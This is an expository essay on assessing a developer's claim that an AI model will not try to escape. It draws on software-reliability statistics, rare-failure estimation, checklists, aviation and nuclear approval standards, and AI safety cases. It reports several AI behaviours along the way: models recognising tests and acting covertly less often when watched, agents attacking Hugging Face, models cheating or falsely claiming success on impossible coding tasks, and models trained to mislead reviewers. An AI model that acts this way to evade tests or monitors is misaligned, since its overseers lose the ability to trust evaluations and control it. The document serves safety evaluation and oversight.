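Suppose the reviewer therefore starts out 90% confident that the model never tries to escape. How much the 10,000 clean episodes add to that confidence depends on how often a model that does try to escape would try. If it would try once in 1,000 episodes on average, it would almost certainly have done so during the test, so the reviewer's doubt falls from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. If it would try only once in 100,000 episodes, the doubt falls only to 9.1%.

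Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but engineers had to worry more about whether the simulation was faithful and whether they could trust the software judging the results. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

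They also pointed out that the 1993 paper set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate, although people often cite it as proof that nobody can demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The lowest rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that test inputs have the same mix as inputs in real use. Ladkin stresses that the match has to be exact, because a single unusual input can cause a failure. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

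Rewording a request can change how often a language model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave a harmful answer about once in 5,000 tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 45% of the time when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". This was the worst of 25 rewordings, but a widely used model will receive far more than 25.

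A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats, which is a problem for escape tests because they have the model act as an agent.

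A model's test results can change if it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. Testers can search the written reasoning for signs of this awareness, but this will work less well on models that do part of their reasoning internally, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does.

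Suppose the model in the invented case recognises 99% of test episodes and never tries to escape in those. Only the other 100 episodes are evidence about how it acts when it believes the situation is real, so the bound for real use rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. If it recognises every test, more episodes of the same kind will not help. Testers would do better to make the episodes realistic, for example by copying them from records of actual work.

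### Trials that depend on each other

The formulas also assume that trials are independent. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail on 29 February 2020. They conclude that most software violates the assumption, because it stores information from one run to the next or depends on surroundings that change.

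Ladkin is less pessimistic, and points out that a program often meets the condition if it returns to the same starting state after every task. A chatbot that starts each conversation fresh comes close, but an AI agent that keeps notes does not, and neither do agents that exchange messages, like those in the Hugging Face attack. Daniels and Tudor add that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that one copy will run safely for a month.

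The episodes may be near-copies of each other. If the developer made 10,000 episodes by running 200 tasks 50 times each, and the model always does the same thing in the same task, there are only 200 independent trials. The bound is then 1.5%, 50 times what the reviewer thought.

### Failures that nobody notices

The count of zero attempts is only as reliable as the method of detecting them. People cannot read 10,000 long transcripts closely, so developers usually have another AI model judge them. If the judge detects a share d of the attempts, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). A judge that detects half of the attempts raises the bound to 6 in 10,000, and one that detects a tenth raises it to 30 in 10,000.

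The reviewer can estimate d by planting some attempts, as with errors in a written argument. But a capable model might disguise its own attempts better than the planted ones, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade detection altogether. The formula fails in that case because d would be zero for the attempts that matter most.

### Making rare failures more common

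Language models choose words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

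Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an altered copy of each model by shifting its internal state in a direction associated with harmful answers. The copy gave harmful answers more often, so they weighted each one in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it.

Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original would give it 1 time in 100,000. Each appearance then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. In 500 tries the copy gives the answer about 50 times, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 1/10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

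The developer in the invented case could make a copy of the model more likely to escape and run the same episodes. If this reduced the number of episodes needed by as much as it did in the experiments, 10,000 episodes would provide as much evidence as 100,000 to 200,000 ordinary ones, and a clean result would lower the bound to between 1.5 and 3 in 100,000. That is a large assumption, because the experiments covered single answers and not long tasks with tools. The copy also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original, because if it hardly ever tries a route by which the original would escape, the estimate will usually be too low.

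### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Even if no test episode ends in failure, some may come closer than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues use such differences to forecast failures in a much larger set of requests. For each request in a small sample, they measure the chance p that the model misbehaves. They then fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it, using a scale on which theory predicts that the extremes will be roughly linear. In practice, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The table shows an invented case with a factor of 0.7.

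| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance that the worst request causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1 in 134 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 31 |
| 1 million | 2.4 | 1 in 11 |

A developer who could test only 1,000 requests would measure the first two rows and calculate the rest. Nothing in those two rows looks alarming, but the developer would forecast that a million requests will include one that causes a failure in 1 of every 11 tries.

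Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the case where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one.

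For the invented submission, this method could warn the reviewer early that some clean episodes were near misses, but it could not support the claim itself. Going from 10,000 episodes to a billion uses means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, while Jones and colleagues tested at most three and drew all their requests from the same source. The method also fits a line to measured chances, so it cannot be used if the model's chance of trying to escape is too small to measure in every episode.

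Later work has tried to make such forecasts more accurate or to produce them with less computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure the chances, and predicted the worst cases among unseen requests well. But they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each request between the sample and the unseen set, so nearly every unseen request was a version of one they had already measured. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores are easier to forecast. A reviewer would then have to check that the scores still reflected the real risk.

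### Estimating what no test has shown

Importance sampling needs examples of the failure, and for some failures nobody can find one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate how often that code would appear by treating the output as random. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might present a similar problem.

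Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a language model would produce a particular word or word fragment. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and the true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, whereas Wu and Hilton used about 4 billion runs to establish the true rates.

One method can estimate the probability of a rare failure that no one has seen. It splits the model's internal state into two parts, records both in each run, and then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into more than 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the failure. The estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently, and a similar assumption failed for the separately written programs. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance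 sampling. To compare such methods, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, since underestimates can hide real failures.

Wu and Hilton suggest that this research could eventually help with models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Testers would define a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across that range. The research would add nothing to the invented submission today, because the experiments covered only single-word outputs from tiny models, and an escape attempt is a long series of actions.

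### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release the model to a few users and expand access gradually as long as no failures appear. The inputs are then real, and if the model checks whether it is being tested, the situation it examines is real too.

For a reviewer with no prior beliefs, 10,000 clean episodes still leave a 9% chance of an attempt in the next 1,000 uses, which is far above the reviewer's target. To keep that chance below 1 in 1,000, the first stage could include only ten uses.

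Releasing a model in stages can prevent repeated escape attempts, though it does not make a first attempt less likely. If the model tries to escape 3 times in 10,000 uses, a full release with a billion uses a year would lead to about 800 attempts a day. In a staged release, operators who noticed the first attempt could stop the release before there were more.

New faults can keep appearing as use grows. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Developers will rarely see such faults until thousands of customers use the software. A system with a good service record can still fail. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

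The reviewer in the invented case could refuse the 12-month claim and instead approve a small first stage on closely monitored machines with a complete log. This would be reasonable if the operators could stop and undo whatever the model tried first. It would give little protection against a model that waited for a wider release before trying anything.

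## Checklists and approval standards in other fields

The reviewer in the invented case still has to judge the 60-item release checklist. A checklist helps people who know what to do but might forget to do it. If one item reads "Confirm that every approved machine sends its logs to the monitoring team", an engineer who forgot to connect a new machine will probably notice when they reach it.

A checklist gives much less protection against a false belief shared by all the people who wrote it. If they all believe that the model's written reasoning reveals its plans, they may add an item requiring staff to read it. Staff could complete that item carefully every time and still miss an escape plan that the model never wrote down.

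### The surgical checklist

Much of the evidence on checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on eight hospitals in eight countries that adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team confirms the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and that nobody has left a sponge inside the patient. Only two of the measures, antibiotics and a blood-oxygen monitor, needed significant resources. All eight hospitals already had both but used them inconsistently.

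The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff also gave antibiotics at the right time to 83% of the patients who needed them, up from 56%. They took all six of the safety measures the researchers tracked for 57% of patients, up from 34%.

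Fewer skipped steps may not explain the whole improvement, because the two did not always go together.

| Hospital | Patients who received all six measures, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1%, 94.2% | 11.6%, 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6%, 55.3% | 7.8%, 6.3% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 21.4%, 5.5% |

Hospital 5 had the largest fall in complications, although no patient there received all six measures in either period. But its staff gave antibiotics on time to 96% of patients, up from 30%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At hospital 1 the tracked measures hardly changed, so something else must have reduced complications. It may have been the team briefings that came with the checklist, which the researchers could not measure, or the staff's knowledge that they were part of a study.

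A much larger study found no clear benefit. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each introduced its checklist. There were 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both changes could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving of the death rate that Haynes and colleagues reported.

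Ontario's hospitals may not have used the checklist properly. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody checked how well. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial on the study, written by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, where staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed the whole checklist and did not fall for the others. Much of that difference probably comes from which patients were in each group, since a team may, for example, skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway.

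The hospitals in the WHO study also each had a local project leader, training, and a visit from the researchers, while Ontario did not require formal team training. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day cases, which are usually less dangerous. Even in the WHO study, the fall in deaths at hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected either study's results.

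A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the WHO checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. However, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, points out that the trial left out the 26% of operations in which staff should have followed the checklist but did not. If staff tended to skip it in difficult cases, leaving those out would make the checklist look more effective than it was.

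Surgical checklists therefore probably help when teams use them well, but few researchers have studied how teams use them. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% described how staff completed the list. The reviewer in the invented case should likewise give little weight to 60 ticks unless each is supported by evidence that another person can inspect, such as a log or a test result.

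### An error budget for 60 items

An error budget divides the total risk the reviewer will accept among the parts of a submission. Suppose the reviewer lets the checklist use the whole target of 1 in 1,000. This is generous, because it leaves nothing for the other parts. Shared equally, the budget for each item is:

0.001 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.0000167, or about 1.7 in 100,000

Suppose there is a 1% chance that any given item is defective, meaning that the condition it describes does not hold. Suppose also that a defect nobody notices has a 10% chance of being fatal, which here means that it makes the developer's claim false. If m is the share of defects that the check misses, the risk from one item is 0.01 × m × 0.1. To stay within the budget:

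0.01 × m × 0.1 ≤ 0.0000167, so m ≤ 1.67%

The check must therefore miss no more than about 1 defect in 60. People often miss many more. The table applies some measured and estimated miss rates to the whole checklist, for which the risk is about 0.06 × m.

| Basis for the miss rate | Defects missed | Risk from 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| Swain and Guttmann's estimate for skipping an item on a list with boxes to tick | 0.3% | 1 in 5,600 |
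| The reviewer's budget | 1.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Surgical patients not monitored for blood oxygen, after the checklist | 3.2% | 1 in 520 |
| Swain and Guttmann's estimate for routine checks of another person's work | 10% | 1 in 170 |
| Surgical patients not given antibiotics at the right time, after the checklist | 17.4% | 1 in 96 |
| Surgical patients without the recommended drips before operations with heavy expected bleeding, after the checklist | 36.8% | 1 in 45 |

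The surgical figures come from Haynes and colleagues, who counted steps that staff left out. Defects can get through when someone skips an item or ticks it without looking properly, so omission rates are a lower bound on what a check of the same quality would miss. The comparison is rough, since an engineer preparing a release has more time than a surgical team.

The reviewer can meet the budget in several ways. If two people check every item independently and each misses 10% of defects, together they miss 1%, and the total risk is 6 in 10,000. If better engineering reduces the share of defective items from 1% to 0.1%, a single check can miss up to 17%. A second safeguard that makes a missed defect less likely to be fatal would also help.

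Showing that a checking method is good enough takes a larger test than people might expect. Daniels and Tudor describe a trial in which three people, each using a different method, looked for 48 errors that the organisers had planted in designs for car software. All three found all 48, and the person using an automated tool from Tudor's company also found one that nobody had planted. Finding all 48 planted errors shows, with 95% confidence, only that a method misses fewer than about 6% of errors. To show at the same confidence that it misses no more than 1.67%, a reviewer would have to plant about 180 errors, and the method would have to find them all.

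The calculation also treats defects in different items as independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an assumption behind the whole list is false, and a 10% chance that this would be fatal. The resulting 0.1% risk would use up the entire budget, however carefully people checked the 60 items.

### How regulated fields approve software

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants cannot test critical software long enough to show that it meets their numerical targets, so they rely heavily on evidence about how engineers built and checked it.

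DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, and sets objectives for each. For example, the developer must show that tests cover every requirement and that every part of the code serves a requirement. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who verifies a piece of work did not produce it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
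|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program opens a valve only if the pressure is high and the pilot has pressed a button. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the pressure high, and one with only the button pressed. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

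IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, prescribes techniques according to the safety integrity level (SIL). Its tables mark each technique as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation either way. For example, the standard makes no recommendation about using mathematical notation to specify the safety requirements at SIL 1, but highly recommends it at SIL 4. A developer must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. Higher levels also require a more independent assessor, ranging from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

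IEC 61508 also describes how engineers could use a record of past operation to support a claim about existing software. According to the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, SIL 2 requires 3,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, and SIL 3 requires 30,000. The 10,000 test episodes without a failure in the invented case would therefore be enough for SIL 2. But the method depends on the same conditions as the rule of three, and the developer has not shown that they hold.

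Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that opened in 1995, shows how a safety case can combine several kinds of evidence. Its primary protection system uses software to shut down the reactor when measurements go outside safe limits. The regulator wanted both evidence that the developers had followed excellent engineering practice and an independent assessment. This assessment included mathematical analysis of the source code, a comparison of that code with the compiled program, and tests on simulated reactor faults.

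The station also has a secondary protection system, which uses hardware that runs no software, so a software error should not disable both systems. Suppose the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands and the secondary once in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 million demands. The designers chose different technology to make independence more plausible, but both designs could still rest on the same wrong assumption about what happens inside a reactor during an accident.

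### Whether following a process makes software safe

Following a process does not establish how often the software fails. Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C includes a warning that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. A developer could satisfy all 71 objectives and still not know whether the program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that regulators had to decide on other grounds whether airliner software was good enough, but thought those grounds provided far less assurance than was needed.

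Daniels and Tudor reply that by 2021, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service and airlines had used software developed to DO-178C or its similar predecessor for almost 30 years. In that time, no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly.

For a rough calculation, suppose that 15,000 aircraft with such software flew 3,000 hours a year for 29 years, or about 1.3 billion hours in total. By the rule of three, that record would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of these losses at about one in 430 million hours. This is far below the one catastrophic accident in 10 million hours that regulators had in mind for a whole airliner, but not low enough to show that any single kind of failure meets the limit of one in a billion hours.

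This reply is in some tension with Daniels and Tudor's argument, in the same paper, that such statistics usually mislead people about software. Their defence works better as a claim about the process than about any one program. If engineers have used a process many times with good results, they have reason to trust it on the next project, provided that project resembles the earlier ones. A new AI model may not resemble its predecessors closely enough, and AI developers have no process with a 30-year record of good results.

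The record also leaves out accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway after its braking systems engaged late. A requirement allowed them to engage only when both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link in aviation software, and their most serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

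### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

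Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the tail when it should not. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so it classified the failure as "major" in normal flight, two categories below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

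The classification determined how strict the later checks would be. US rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. A "major" failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Engineers could then follow the rules for a major failure and still produce a dangerous aircraft.

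During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and some FAA officials did not know about the change. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

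The invented submission could contain a similar mistake. The developer might classify an escape attempt as a minor incident because it assumes operators will respond to an alarm within ten minutes. Every later item on the checklist might then be less strict than it should be. The reviewer should test that assumption early, on an ordinary night shift, with all the other alarms that a real attempt would set off. If the developer later gives the model new tools, somebody should repeat the test.

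### AI practice in late 2026

AI developers have adopted some of these practices, mostly through documents they write themselves. Companies publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a system card with each new model reporting its test results. The Preparedness Framework resembles DO-178C in that models in a higher tier need stronger safeguards. It also has the weakness that the 737 MAX exposed. If testers underestimate what a model can do, they put it in too low a tier, and staff may then follow the framework correctly but apply safeguards that are too weak.

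After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. In it, OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the check from release to training, when a model may already be able to attack other systems. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

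OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines contain several checks that engineers in older industries would recognise. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone from another team must write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should immediately begin a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

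Under one rule, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, which avoids relying on the kind of assumption Boeing made about its pilots. OpenAI would also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do, give auditors enough access to check the safety case, and publish the findings after investigating a serious incident. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice.

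By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for each model: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to reach the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their restrictions. These continuing attacks can reveal a false belief about the restrictions that no checklist item would test.

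The decisions about these stages remain inside the company. OpenAI says an internal safety group *may* review them and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. In a nuclear safety case, the regulator can refuse to let the plant operate. The colleague who writes OpenAI's dissent report is more independent than the training team but has the same employer. IEC 61508 would require more independence than that for a SIL 4 system.

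Outside reviewers have less power than a nuclear regulator. OpenAI lets four outside firms inspect its models, but inspection agreements do not give them the power to block a release. AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could give reviewers the common set of objectives they currently lack, although its founders would be the companies whose models it covers.

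Governments have started to turn some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them choose most of the tests and limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers models released to outsiders, but covers models used inside the company only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The Hugging Face attack happened before any release, so a framework that covered only released models would have applied too late.

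Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 are meant to bring in outside checks. An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor compares the company's conduct with. An auditor who uses the company's own framework can find a test that staff skipped or a safeguard they never installed. But a company could pass such an audit with a framework based on a false assumption, just as the MCAS software met its requirements.

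| Element of the older standards | AI practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stricter checks where failure would be worse | Present in OpenAI's framework, but the company assigns the tiers |
| A written safety case before the risk begins | Introduced at OpenAI, without the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power |
| Independent review | Partly present, through colleagues and invited evaluators |
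| An outside body that must approve the system | Missing in the United States |
| Agreed objectives that apply to every developer | Missing, though companies plan a standards body |
| A way to trace each part of the system to a requirement | Missing for the model itself, possible for the software around it |
| Public investigation of failures | Present in OpenAI's guidelines, but the company investigates itself |
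| A long service record for the approval process | Missing |

Developers could add some of the missing elements fairly quickly by agreeing on objectives or giving an outside body the power to refuse approval. Tracing each part of a model to a requirement is harder. An engineer can say which requirement a line of aircraft software serves, but nobody can do this for the billions of numbers in a language model.

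When several companies are involved, there can also be risks that none of them is responsible for. The proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* left out companies that build products on frontier models. Such a company might connect a model to a tool that the original safety case didn't cover. The older industries that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes keep a safety case up to date until the system is retired, so a change like this would require them to review the case again.

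In the invented case, the reviewer could borrow the idea of a dissent report and ask an outside team to write its own release checklist. The team should see the claim and a description of the system, but not the developer's 60 items. If the team's checklist includes a condition that the developer left out, such as testing how operators respond when several alarms sound at once, the reviewer has found a gap that checking the 60 items, however carefully, would not have revealed.

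## Reviewing research written by AI systems

AI systems may have written much of the hypothetical submission, including the ten research papers its assumptions are based on. If so, the reviewer has to judge work whose mistakes may differ from those a person would make.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. They argue that even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, the agents could produce a compelling safety assessment that is badly wrong, because reviewers would miss some of its errors.

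### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The argument depends on whether the agents' task is crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they cannot write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Their example is 19th-century physicists, who widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

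| Task in the invented case | Kind of task |
|---|---|
| Checking that the theorem's proof is valid | Crisp |
| Judging whether the written argument is clear | Fuzzy, but fairly easy to supervise |
| Judging whether experiments on weaker models say anything about this one | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |

Tasks that look well defined often require judgment. An agent that runs escape tests also chooses which behaviour to look for, how to build the test setting and how to read an ambiguous transcript. If agents later design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

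People also make mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written errors to be harder to catch because training favours whatever reviewers approve, the mistakes do not resemble human ones, there is far more to read, and some arguments may be beyond human understanding. AI-written papers may also share mistakes, which matters when someone combines the papers' results into one probability.

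### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can teach a model to mislead reviewers. Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct. Training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted the models' wrong work more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

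In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct work. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The models were not rewarded for explaining their answers well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A reviewer who relies on how convincing a paper is can therefore accept wrong work and reject sound work.

These models were much weaker than today's, and the evaluators had little time. Newer models still falsely claim success. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew that no honest solution existed, but someone reading a new research paper does not know whether one exists.

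### Mistakes unlike human ones

An AI agent might write a test for scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Bowkis and colleagues use this example because a human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it. The mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to extra processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions.

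The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the author who graded it called a "huge leap". The other grader found the experimental choices bizarre. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

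The mistakes were strange, but the graders had little trouble seeing them. This is some evidence against the idea that alien mistakes are hard to spot, though there were only two papers and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, unlike the reviewer in the invented case. Neither paper was good enough to test the main worry, which is about work that looks right but is wrong.

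The agents' response to criticism is more troubling. They could consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, so a paper can become harder to fault without getting much better even when its author isn't trying to deceive anyone.

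One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation as important context in their final reports. A developer could also cite a lenient review, so the reviewer should ask for every AI review of the ten papers, including the unfavourable ones.

### More research than people can read

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much more successful use of AI systems as researchers. The study covered ten failures that public benchmarks can already measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

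For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

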